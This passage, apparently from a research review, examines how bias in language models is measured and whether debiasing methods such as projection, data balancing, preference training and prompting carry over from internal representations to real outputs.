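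*Harsher on Male?* (2026), which compares how models judge men and women in the same conflicts, found that extended reasoning didn't consistently narrow the newer asymmetries and sometimes widened them. A model that has learned to avoid unfairness to women may not generalise this to men.

### Do hidden associations matter?

Xu and colleagues argue that tests should examine a model's responses because users see those, not its probabilities. On this view, an association that never changes an answer harms nobody, and using extra tokens before treating two applicants alike does not make the treatment unequal. Developers could also waste effort or damage useful knowledge by trying to remove associations that have no effect.

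The usual reply is that an association may affect answers in a setting nobody has tested. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* treats implicit associations as possible signs of undiscovered discrimination. The aligned Llama model, for example, rejected stereotypes about race when asked directly but reproduced them when the word "black" was ambiguous. Testing GPT-5.5 only on the children's sentences would also have missed its large gap in the dilemmas.

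Both failures eventually appeared in the models' answers, so they support testing a wider range of answers at least as much as they support looking inside the model. Internal evidence is more useful when it predicts where the next failure will occur. Sun and colleagues' finding suggests looking for questions in which race matters but the wording doesn't make that obvious. Token counts would also be useful if they predicted which requests a model will answer unfairly.

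## Does removing bias in one place remove it elsewhere?

If bias sits in one component and later stages inherit it, correcting that component should also correct the finished system. Steed, Panda and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, call this testable prediction the bias transfer hypothesis. Projection depends heavily on it because developers who edit word vectors usually care about the application that will use them, such as a hiring tool or content filter.

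### Word vectors and the systems built on them

Many papers have judged debiased word vectors by their WEAT scores. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study showing that a better score meant a fairer application. To find out, they trained hundreds of models on vectors they had made either less or more biased.

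They changed the bias in two ways. Before training the vectors, they deleted up to 5% of the text, either stereotyped sentences ("She was a talented housekeeper") to lower the bias or counter-stereotyped ones to raise it. After training, they used an algorithm to move chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. They avoided projection because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves a word's neighbours in place, so they expected projection to improve WEAT without affecting applications.

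The researchers then fed the altered vectors into systems for coreference or hate speech detection, which could not change the vectors. They compared WEAT scores with the gaps between groups in precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They used both word2vec and fastText vectors. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.

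| Task and bias | Relationship between WEAT and the gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive after editing the vectors but negative after editing the text |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive; negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None overall; positive or negative in a few subsets |

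Even the choice of vector algorithm could reverse the bias. Before any debiasing, precision with fastText vectors trained on English tweets was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec vectors, it was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

These results could mean that bias in the vectors hardly matters, or that WEAT measures the wrong part of it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) partly separates the two possibilities by running WEAT on words taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech, so the mismatch between WEAT's usual words and those in the tests explains only part of the original result. A coreference system can use the closeness of "nurse" and "she" to link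 the two words directly, whereas a hate speech detector has less use for it. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero still corresponded to a gap of about 10 F1 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

There is also evidence that editing vectors can work. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that an LSTM, an older type of language model, stored gender information in a small part of its input embeddings, and that changing the bias there also changed it downstream.

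### Two sources of the same stereotype

Fine-tuning changes a model after the developer has debiased it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered the language model RoBERTa and then fine-tuned it for one of two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments, using almost 130,000 examples from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

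For the biographies, they applied the projection method SentenceDebias at various strengths. It reduced RoBERTa's tendency to match pronouns with stereotyped jobs, but after fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose pronouns were "he/him" as one whose pronouns were "she/her". They also replaced RoBERTa's weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned in pretraining. The fine-tuned classifier still had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, so the biographies alone must have been enough to create the bias.

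To compare the two influences, Steed and colleagues fitted the regression

log(TPR_she / TPR_he) = β₀ + β₁U + β₂D + controls

where TPR is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly, U is the pretrained model's bias about that occupation, and D is the share of its biographies that use "she". Reducing U by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. A 10% increase in D went with a 6.5% rise. Pretraining mattered more for toxicity. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's negative associations with a group went with 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group.

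Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't work either. When Steed and colleagues equalised the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed. For toxicity, they deleted comments that mentioned groups by name. The table shows how closely the resulting biases matched those of the ordinary model.

| Starting model | Comments that mention groups | Correlation with the ordinary model's biases |
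|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Toxic ones deleted | 0.99 |
| Pretrained | All deleted | 0.93 |
| Random weights | All kept | 0.64 |
| Random weights | All deleted | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when neither pretraining nor the fine-tuning data supplied the stereotype. A pretrained model can label the single word "gay" toxic even if the word never appears in its fine-tuning data, presumably because the word was used as an insult in its pretraining data. A model with random weights can learn the same prejudice from a small number of comments. Correcting one source can therefore fail even if it contributes to the bias, because the other supplies the same stereotype. For the same reason, a small regression coefficient for pretraining shows only that pretraining adds little once the fine-tuning data are taken into account. Pretraining could still cause harm if the fine-tuning data were better.

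The correlations compare the pattern of disparities, not their size, so if every disparity shrank by half, the correlation would still be 1. On the toxicity task, starting from random weights modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases. It also cut accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the two classifiers are not close substitutes.

### When mitigation survives more training

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success by debiasing RoBERTa while it learned a task. They then kept the encoder, attached a new classifier and fine-tuned both on other data without further debiasing.

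For hate speech, they penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". If φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction when word w is removed from text x, the training objective is

task loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where the sum runs over the listed group words in the text and α sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the hate score from 0.7 to 0.2, the penalty is 0.25α. For dialect and gender, the table gives results for adversarial training.

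The first three rows show the gap in false alarms between sentences that mention particular groups and all sentences, measured on artificial test sentences. The fourth shows the percentage of tweets in African American English flagged as toxic or spam, and the last shows the WinoBias gap. Lower is better in every row. Gab and Stormfront are collections of posts from two websites.

| First dataset → second dataset | Second dataset only | Both, no mitigation | Both, mitigation on the first | Second only, with mitigation |
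|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxic tweets → other toxic tweets | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | — |

Mitigation on the first dataset helped in every row compared with the same two rounds of training without it. But some of the improvement on hate speech came from the extra training, and the difference between 14.0 and 12.2 is smaller than the variation between runs. In the last row, training on biographies made the coreference system more biased, and mitigation removed only about half of the added bias. Debiasing directly on the second dataset worked much better for hate speech but did not help with dialect.

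Freezing the encoder to preserve the mitigation often made the final classifier worse. In the dialect experiment, the share of tweets flagged rose from 18.8% to 35.2%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder limits what the classifier can learn and pushes it towards simple, misleading correlations.

Steed and colleagues regard these results as compatible with their own, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. The type of mitigation probably matters. Jin and colleagues found that their penalty made the model rely less on group words, and that the next round of training initially put little pressure on the model to change that. Projection removes information but doesn't train the model to solve a task without it. The amount of later training may matter too, because 400,000 biographies give a model far more opportunity to relearn a stereotype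 than a few hundred would.

### Information that is present but unused

A model can also contain information about gender without using it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for how well a biography fits "surgeon" and one for gender, and the last layer computes

score = fit + w × gender

Suppose a classifier's score is fit plus w times gender, with gender coded as 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. If a man and a woman both have a fit of 0.8, a weight w of 0.4 gives the man 1.0 and the woman 0.6. Setting w to zero gives both 0.8, although a probe could still detect their gender from the representation. If someone later retrains the last layer on skewed data, w can return to 0.4. If the gender number were zero for everyone, no value of w could give the two different scores.

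Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, looked for this in real models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on debiased data and then probed its representations for gender. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to record everyone's gender without the representations, divided by the number needed with a probe that learns from the representations as it goes. For example, recording the gender of 1,000 people takes 1,000 bits when both genders are equally likely. If the probe reduces this to 250, compression is 4. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

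They then froze the encoder and retrained only the last layer on the original, biased biographies. Bias in the table is the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the classifier recognises women than men in that occupation.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
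| Balanced by deleting biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Deleting biographies appeared to be by far the best method until Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer and most of the bias returned. In another test, they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a last layer on the balanced data. Bias fell to 0.15, so the classifier had stopped using associations that were still available to it.

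Compression reveals superficial debiasing less clearly than Orgad and colleagues suggest. Removing names and gendered words gave the lowest compression but hardly reduced bias on this measure, so retraining had little bias to restore. After retraining, that model was no less biased than the one trained on fewer biographies, despite having half the compression. How much bias returns also depends on the measure. On a test of whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for women and men, the model trained on fewer biographies kept nearly all its improvement.

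Balancing worked here before the retraining, but it had almost no effect for Steed and colleagues, who used the same collection of biographies. One likely reason is that they had already removed the pronouns. Balancing can stop a classifier from using "she" as evidence against "surgeon", but it may do less about subtler clues in how people describe their careers.

Debiasing affected the model's internal representations more in coreference. Counterfactual data augmentation reduced compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the WinoBias gap from 6.6 points to 2.3. After retraining on the original data, the gap rose only to 3.7. Across all the coreference models, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap, while a version of WEAT for newer models accounted for 25%. Compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the table's occupation measure before retraining and 30% afterwards.

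Part of compression's advantage came from measuring it on the same data as the application bias. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the occupation comparison but measured compression on WinoBias sentences, compression accounted for only 2.5% of the variation. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, also found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not necessarily correlate across 19 language models. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis, describes many contradictory results as impossible to reconcile because the metrics differ in small ways. That seems too pessimistic for coreference, where matching the words in the two tests resolved much of the conflict.

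### Robust models that encode shortcuts more clearly

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) mostly found more trace of a shortcut in models that no longer followed it. If debiasing worked by removing information, there should have been less. The researchers trained BERT on MNLI, where word overlap is the shortcut, and used a probe to predict from BERT's representation of a sentence pair whether all the words in the second sentence also appeared in the first.

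Besides product of experts, they tested debiased focal loss,

−(1 − b)^γ log p

where p and b are the probabilities that the main and weak models give to the correct answer. With γ at 1, this is ordinary reweighting. Raising γ reduces the influence of easy examples further, so a pair with b at 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 when γ is 1 and 0.0001 when it is 4. Confidence regularisation instead trains the model to be less certain on examples that the shortcut solves.

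| Training | Compression of word overlap | Accuracy when overlap misleads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | — |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0 |

All the debiased models were more accurate when the shortcut failed, yet the probe could detect the shortcut more easily in each of them. Increasing γ made it easier still. In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, robustness and compression correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76, though each coefficient came from only six to eight models. On another dataset, SNLI, however, two methods improved robustness while lowering compression.

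A plausible explanation is that a model has to detect when a shortcut is present in order to ignore it. That would fit the experiment by Clark and colleagues in which the main model learned to cancel an artificial clue. Word overlap and negation also carry real information about meaning, so Mendelson and Belinkov don't consider greater accessibility necessarily bad. But further training on ordinary data could make the model rely on the shortcut again, as retraining the last layer did with gender.

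A method can improve robustness without making shortcuts more accessible. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found that existing methods made shortcuts easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, made several of them harder to extract. Orgad and colleagues also got mixed results for gender, with some methods raising compression and others lowering it.

### Bias in prompted models

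Prompting involves no new training that could overwrite old associations or add others, so one would expect bias to carry over more consistently than with fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They used one measure throughout, to avoid the mismatch between tests that affected earlier studies. The measure is calculated for each occupation in WinoBias, as the percentage of sentences with a male pronoun in which the model picks that occupation, minus the percentage with a female pronoun. If a model picks "nurse" in 30% of sentences with "he" and 80% with "she", the score for "nurse" is −50. They calculated this first from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

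The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. On BBQ questions, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Prompting can reduce the amount of bias even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, a prompt without examples reduced the average size of the scores from 22.0 to 9.9, while the occupations stayed in much the same order.

Prompts designed to reduce bias rarely removed the correlation. One method, which first replaces the people in a question with neutral placeholders, lowered it to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, but only to between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models. Another prompt stated reversed stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", and turned the correlation negative in three of the four models, as far as −0.80 in Llama 3 70B. A strong negative correlation means the model's old associations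 still shape its answers, but in the opposite direction.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should build fairer pretrained models. That is reasonable given their results, but they didn't test it directly by debiasing a pretrained model and then prompting it. The two measurements also used the same sentences and the same weights, so a high correlation between them is less surprising than one between, say, pronoun resolution and hiring.

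*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared two tasks that were less alike. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for people with particular Chilean surnames. They then scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the surname changed between versions of each candidate's profile.

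Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common surnames, by up to 62 points in Gemini. The same surnames barely affected the models' decisions. In five models, including Gemini and Claude, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations but was the only model with a statistically detectable preference for elite surnames in its decisions, and that preference was tiny. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, not distinguishable from zero.

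With so few models and almost no discrimination to predict, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. It is better evidence that a model can make a strong association without using it in a decision. Each candidate's profile also contained four pieces of relevant evidence, which left little reason to rely on a surname. An association may matter more when a model has almost no other information, as in the short BBQ questions.

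## Which methods do best when compared directly?

Papers that introduce a debiasing method nearly always report an improvement, but improvements from different papers are hard to compare. In the paper that introduced the projection method SentenceDebias, untreated BERT had an average effect size of 0.354 on six SEAT tests of gender bias, and the method reduced it by 0.098. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), untreated BERT scored 0.620 on six tests of the same kind. The difference between the two untreated scores is much larger than the reduction from SentenceDebias.

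Four studies published between 2021 and 2026 each compared debiasing methods by running them on the same models with the same tests. The methods that did best differed between studies, largely because the studies measured different things.

### Vectors and sentence probabilities

Meade and colleagues compared five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. SentenceDebias and INLP are projection methods, and Self-Debias adjusts only the word probabilities. CDA and dropout both continue the model's training on Wikipedia. Dropout switches off more of the network at random, which may keep it from learning some associations. These are the results for gender bias in BERT, with the ideal score in brackets:

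| Method | SEAT effect (0) | StereoSet (50) | CrowS-Pairs (50) | Language modelling (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 |
| Self-Debias | — | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 |

INLP has the best score on all three bias tests and the worst score for language modelling. Random answers would also get the ideal score of 50 on both stereotype tests, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model. The pattern is clearer in GPT-2, where SentenceDebias improved the StereoSet gender score more than any other method did, from 62.65 to 56.05, but more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 30.2 to 65.5.

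Meade and colleagues consider Self-Debias the strongest of the five methods, although SEAT cannot be used to score it, because SEAT compares vectors and Self-Debias doesn't change them. Self-Debias improved every CrowS-Pairs score for gender, race and religion, and 11 of the 12 StereoSet scores. INLP was much less reliable outside gender. On race, it worsened BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 67.96.

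Some of these figures are very noisy. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items about religion, and SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's score on them from 62.86 to 35.24, which is slightly further from 50 but below it instead of above. Untreated GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT, so the methods had nothing to reduce, and CDA raised the average effect size from 0.113 to 0.480.

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the debiased models on a standard set of language tasks, where most did about as well as the original models. They suspect that fine-tuning restored whatever the models had lost. If so, it could also have restored some of the bias, but they didn't measure bias after fine-tuning.

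Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested whether reducing one type of bias affects others in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025). They used ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and four methods: a prompt, a projection in the second-to-last layer, the same projection in the last five layers, and the weight-editing method BiasEdit. Each run targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias, and they then measured all four types with StereoSet. This gave 160 runs and 640 evaluations.

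The icat score, which combines measures of fairness and language ability, improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of runs. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations of biases that a run did not target. Targeting race, for example, lowered the score on average by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. Chand and colleagues argue that models don't store these categories separately, because texts about a topic such as religion often also concern gender roles and ethnicity.

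That is plausible, but a lower icat score doesn't have to mean more stereotyping, because the score also falls when language modelling gets worse. Average language modelling scores fell in seven of the ten models, which may explain part of the harm to other groups. Religion, where the side effects varied most, had only 78 test items, so a single changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

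BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs. The prompt did so in 45%, the five-layer projection in 42.5% and the one-layer projection in 35%. A change that shuffled the model's preferences at random would lower the score about half the time, so three of the four methods did no better than chance.

The comparison favored BiasEdit because Chand and colleagues trained it on StereoSet examples to make the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options equally likely, which is what earns a good score on StereoSet. It also put the prompt at a disadvantage, since seven of the ten models were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

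### Written answers

Prompting did much better in BiasFreeBench, where Xu and colleagues scored what chat models wrote. They applied four prompting methods and up to four training methods to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only the prompting methods to GPT-4o mini. The main score is the percentage of answers that do not pick the stereotyped person, across 15,678 BBQ questions. On each of the six open models, the average score was 11 to 36 points higher with prompting than with training.

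The table shows the percentage breakdown of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The score is the sum of the first two columns. The last column is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped ones, which was BBQ's original measure of bias on these questions. The paper's breakdowns for supervised fine-tuning conflict with each other.

| Method | "Unknown" | Anti-stereotyped | Stereotyped | Score | Original bias measure |
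|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 27.8 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 19.8 |
| Warning | 22.1 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 17.0 |
| Self-reflection | 66.2 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 82.7 | 0.9 |
| Rewriting the question | 93.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 95.5 | 2.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70.3 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 82.8 | 4.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | — | — | 47.9 | 52.1 | — |
| DPO | 37.3 | 21.3 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 20.1 |
| Task vector | 72.4 | 10.4 | 17.2 | 82.8 | 6.8 |
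| Safe RLHF | 16.3 | 29.8 | 53.9 | 46.1 | 24.1 |

DPO improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Its score rose by six points because the model answered "unknown" more often, but when the model did choose a person, it picked the stereotyped one 66% of the time, up from 63%.

A score that counts anti-stereotyped answers as unbiased can also hide a new bias. After self-reflection, GPT-4o mini picked the anti-stereotyped person in 35.7% of its answers and the stereotyped person in 20.8%. Its score rose from 46.9 to 79.2, although it was still guessing from people's group membership. Du and colleagues, who tested more than 50 open models on the same kind of question, use the original signed measure. On their scale, GPT-4o mini would score about −0.15, which indicates a bias against the stereotype.

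Xu and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold under the original measure, but prompting's lead can become small. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the average score was 73 after prompting and 61 after training, while the original bias measure was 5.3 and 7.0, respectively. The task vector was the best single method for that model, with a score of 93.9, but task vectors seriously harm a model's general abilities.

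Xu and colleagues left out the longer BBQ questions because the added facts would make a model rely less on stereotypes. That makes sense for provoking bias, but it means the test doesn't penalize excessive caution. Rewriting the question led Llama to answer "unknown" 93% of the time, and the experiment cannot show whether it would still do so when the text contained the answer.

The design favours prompting in other ways. The prompts are given with the test question and can name the type of bias it concerns, whereas the fine-tuned models get no such hint. In the StereoSet examples used to train those models, the preferred reply is never "I can't tell". In the examples that Xu and colleagues print, the step-by-step prompt also omits the instruction to choose one of the two people.

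That omission may matter because two of the models, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama trained by DeepSeek, write out their reasoning before answering even without being asked to. They scored 50.3 and 46.8 without any treatment, 61.3 and 57.3 with a warning about bias, and 92.0 and 96.1 with the step-by-step prompt. Since these models already reason, some of the gain from the step-by-step prompt probably comes from its wording.

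Xu and colleagues also tested the methods on 10,195 five-turn conversations, with three automatic judges voting on whether the last answer was biased. The warning, which had almost no effect on Llama's BBQ answers, raised Llama's score on these conversations from 76.8 to 89.2. Rewriting the question, the best method on BBQ, raised it only to 78.8. Step-by-step reasoning did best, at 94.4.

### Several tests at once

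Raj and colleagues used five bias tests to compare their own methods with eleven existing ones on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They measured how far each score was from the ideal, ranked the methods on each test and averaged the ranks. Their revision method, in which the model corrects its first answer using an exercise from psychology, took the top two places on every model, once by itself and once combined with fine-tuning.

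The table gives the original scores of some of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with the ideal score in brackets. DebiasNLG is Wang and Demberg's combination of several debiasing losses, and DebiasLLMs is another training-based method.

| Method | CrowS-Pairs (50) | StereoSet (50) | BBQ, no clear answer (0) | BBQ, clear answer (0) | WinoBias gap (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 58.3 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 27.7 |
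| BiasEdit | 52.1 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 27.7 |
| FairSteer | 65.1 | 60.2 | 22.8 | 6.0 | 22.2 |
| DPO | 63.2 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 35.5 | 27.8 |
| DebiasNLG | 9.4 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| DebiasLLMs | 39.1 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| Revision | 45.8 | 45.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuning and revision | 49.1 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

Most of the existing methods do well on one test and badly on another. DebiasNLG nearly closes the WinoBias gap, but it makes the model prefer the anti-stereotyped sentence in more than 90% of CrowS-Pairs items. DebiasLLMs gets perfect scores on BBQ and widens the WinoBias gap. DPO looks excellent on BBQ questions with no clear answer and terrible on those with one, which BiasFreeBench would not have revealed. (For this DPO baseline, Raj and colleagues cite a paper on search systems that favour machine-written text, so it may be a poor guide to preference training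 on stereotypes.)

A model that has stopped working properly can also get a good bias score. Raj and colleagues therefore tested reasoning with questions about science and about cause and effect. Revision preserved accuracy, and their best results combined an average bias of about 2% with 90% accuracy. DebiasLLMs reached similarly low bias on the Llama models, but only with a large loss of reasoning ability. BiasEdit's version of the 70B model scored a perfect 0 on WinoGender, another pronoun test, but it also scored 0 on StereoSet, where 0 is as far from the ideal as possible.

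Several things weaken the case for revision. Raj and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for revision's improvement over the untreated model, but not for its lead over the other methods. They also ran those other methods themselves, with settings their developers had chosen for different models. FairSteer, for example, greatly reduced bias on unanswerable BBQ questions in its developers' tests, but in this comparison it increased that bias in all three models. One of the two results may depend on the implementation.

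Fine-tuning with revision, the method that ranked first on Llama 3.1 8B, avoided harmful content in open-ended writing mostly by not completing the sentence. Raj and colleagues had another model judge 50 sentence completions for each method. Fine-tuning with revision reduced harm from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6, but its score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Revision without fine-tuning refused much less, but reduced harm only to 0.76.

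The ranking can also change with the type of bias. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* compares five existing methods on Llama 3.2 3B, again by average rank. ReGiFT, a fine-tuning method, came last of the five for gender, with an average rank of 6.8, and first for religion, with 3.4.

### Why the winner depends on the test

A method tends to do best on a test that measures what it changes. INLP edits vectors, and it did best on SEAT's gender tests. BiasEdit equalises the probabilities of paired sentences, and it did best on StereoSet. Prompts change written answers, and they did best when Xu and colleagues scored those answers.

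The advantage often disappears on other tests. BiasEdit left the WinoBias gap in Llama 3.1 unchanged at 27.7 points. When Chand and colleagues measured sentence probabilities, prompting reduced stereotyped preferences in fewer than half of its runs. In each case, the change would carry over only if what the method altered also controlled what the other test measured.

Methods tend to do best on tests that measure what they change, but there are exceptions. On SEAT's race tests, CDA reduced the average effect size in GPT-2 from 0.448 to 0.139, while INLP left it at 0.447, even though INLP acts directly on the vectors that SEAT measures. The group and model can matter more than the match between method and test.

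A developer can learn more from a method's worst result across several tests than from its best one. Revision looks better than the other methods in Raj and colleagues' table by that standard, because it improved every score shown. It is less impressive in free writing, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

### Larger and newer models

None of the four comparisons includes a leading commercial model. The largest model in any of them has 70 billion parameters, and the only closed one is GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

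The results for prompting are the most likely to carry over to larger models and closed ones. Anyone can prompt a closed model. Across five sizes of Qwen 2.5, Xu and colleagues found that the average score after prompting rose steadily with size, while the score after training stayed about the same. They suggest that larger models have more knowledge and reasoning ability that a prompt can use.

Only a closed model's developers can apply projection or editing to it, and these experiments give them little idea of what would happen. Chand and colleagues found that the smaller models generally lost more language ability, so the damage might be milder at a larger scale. There may also be less bias to remove, since untreated Llama 3.3 70B had a WinoBias gap of 14.4 points, about half that of the 8B model. Revision's lead over the other methods narrowed on the 70B model, and revision increased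 bias by about two points on BBQ questions with a clear answer.

The direction of bias has also changed, with many recent models favouring women over identically qualified men in hiring tests. A method that rewards anti-stereotyped answers could make these models less even-handed. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the popular models it tested rated women as more qualified and more hireable but recommended lower pay for them. Two prompt-based methods failed to correct this. A general warning about gender bias may not help much when a model favours women in one part of a decision and men in another.

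For a current model, the comparisons are therefore a better guide to which methods are worth testing than to how well they will work.

### Access, cost and typical failures

Prompting takes little work to set up, but it adds computation to every answer. For the BBQ questions, the warning took 1.2 million tokens in total, self-reflection 1.6 million, step-by-step reasoning 2.2 million and rewriting the question 6.9 million. Raj and colleagues' revision method raised the response time of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* warns that post-processing methods often slow a system down considerably.

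Training costs more at the start but usually adds nothing to the cost of each answer, so it may be cheaper for a heavily used service. The hardware used varies a lot between training methods. Xu and colleagues ran DPO and supervised fine-tuning on two 48-gigabyte graphics cards, but used eight 80-gigabyte cards for task vectors and Safe RLHF.

The table compares the usual version of each family. The implied norm is the result that counts as unbiased under the method, whether or not its developers state it.

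| Family | Access needed | Cost | Implied norm | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the training data | Training data and the means to train | Preparing text and retraining | Groups appear equally often in the same contexts | Bias from earlier training remains |
| Projection | The model's vectors | Low, but fine-tuning may require repeating it | The vectors don't reveal the attribute | Other directions still reveal it |
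| Adversarial training | The training process and group labels | Training with a second network | Equal predictions or equal error rates, depending on what the adversary receives | A new probe recovers the attribute |
| Constrained prediction | Scores for a batch of predictions | Repeated rounds of prediction | Outputs match a chosen ratio, usually that of the training data | Close calls switch, whether right or wrong |
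| Filtering and rewriting output | Word probabilities or finished text | Extra time for each answer | No text that a classifier or word list marks as harmful | Minority dialects and identities disappear |
| Editing or steering components | Weights or activations | From a few minutes' search to training editor networks | Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options are equally likely | The model loses knowledge or treats other groups worse |
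| Preference training | The means to fine-tune, and pairs of answers | High at first, then nothing extra per answer | Answers resemble the preferred examples | The bias reverses, or the model stops saying "unknown" |
| Prompting | The prompt | Longer or slower answers every time | The model avoids bias that it recognises | It refuses needlessly or misses the bias |
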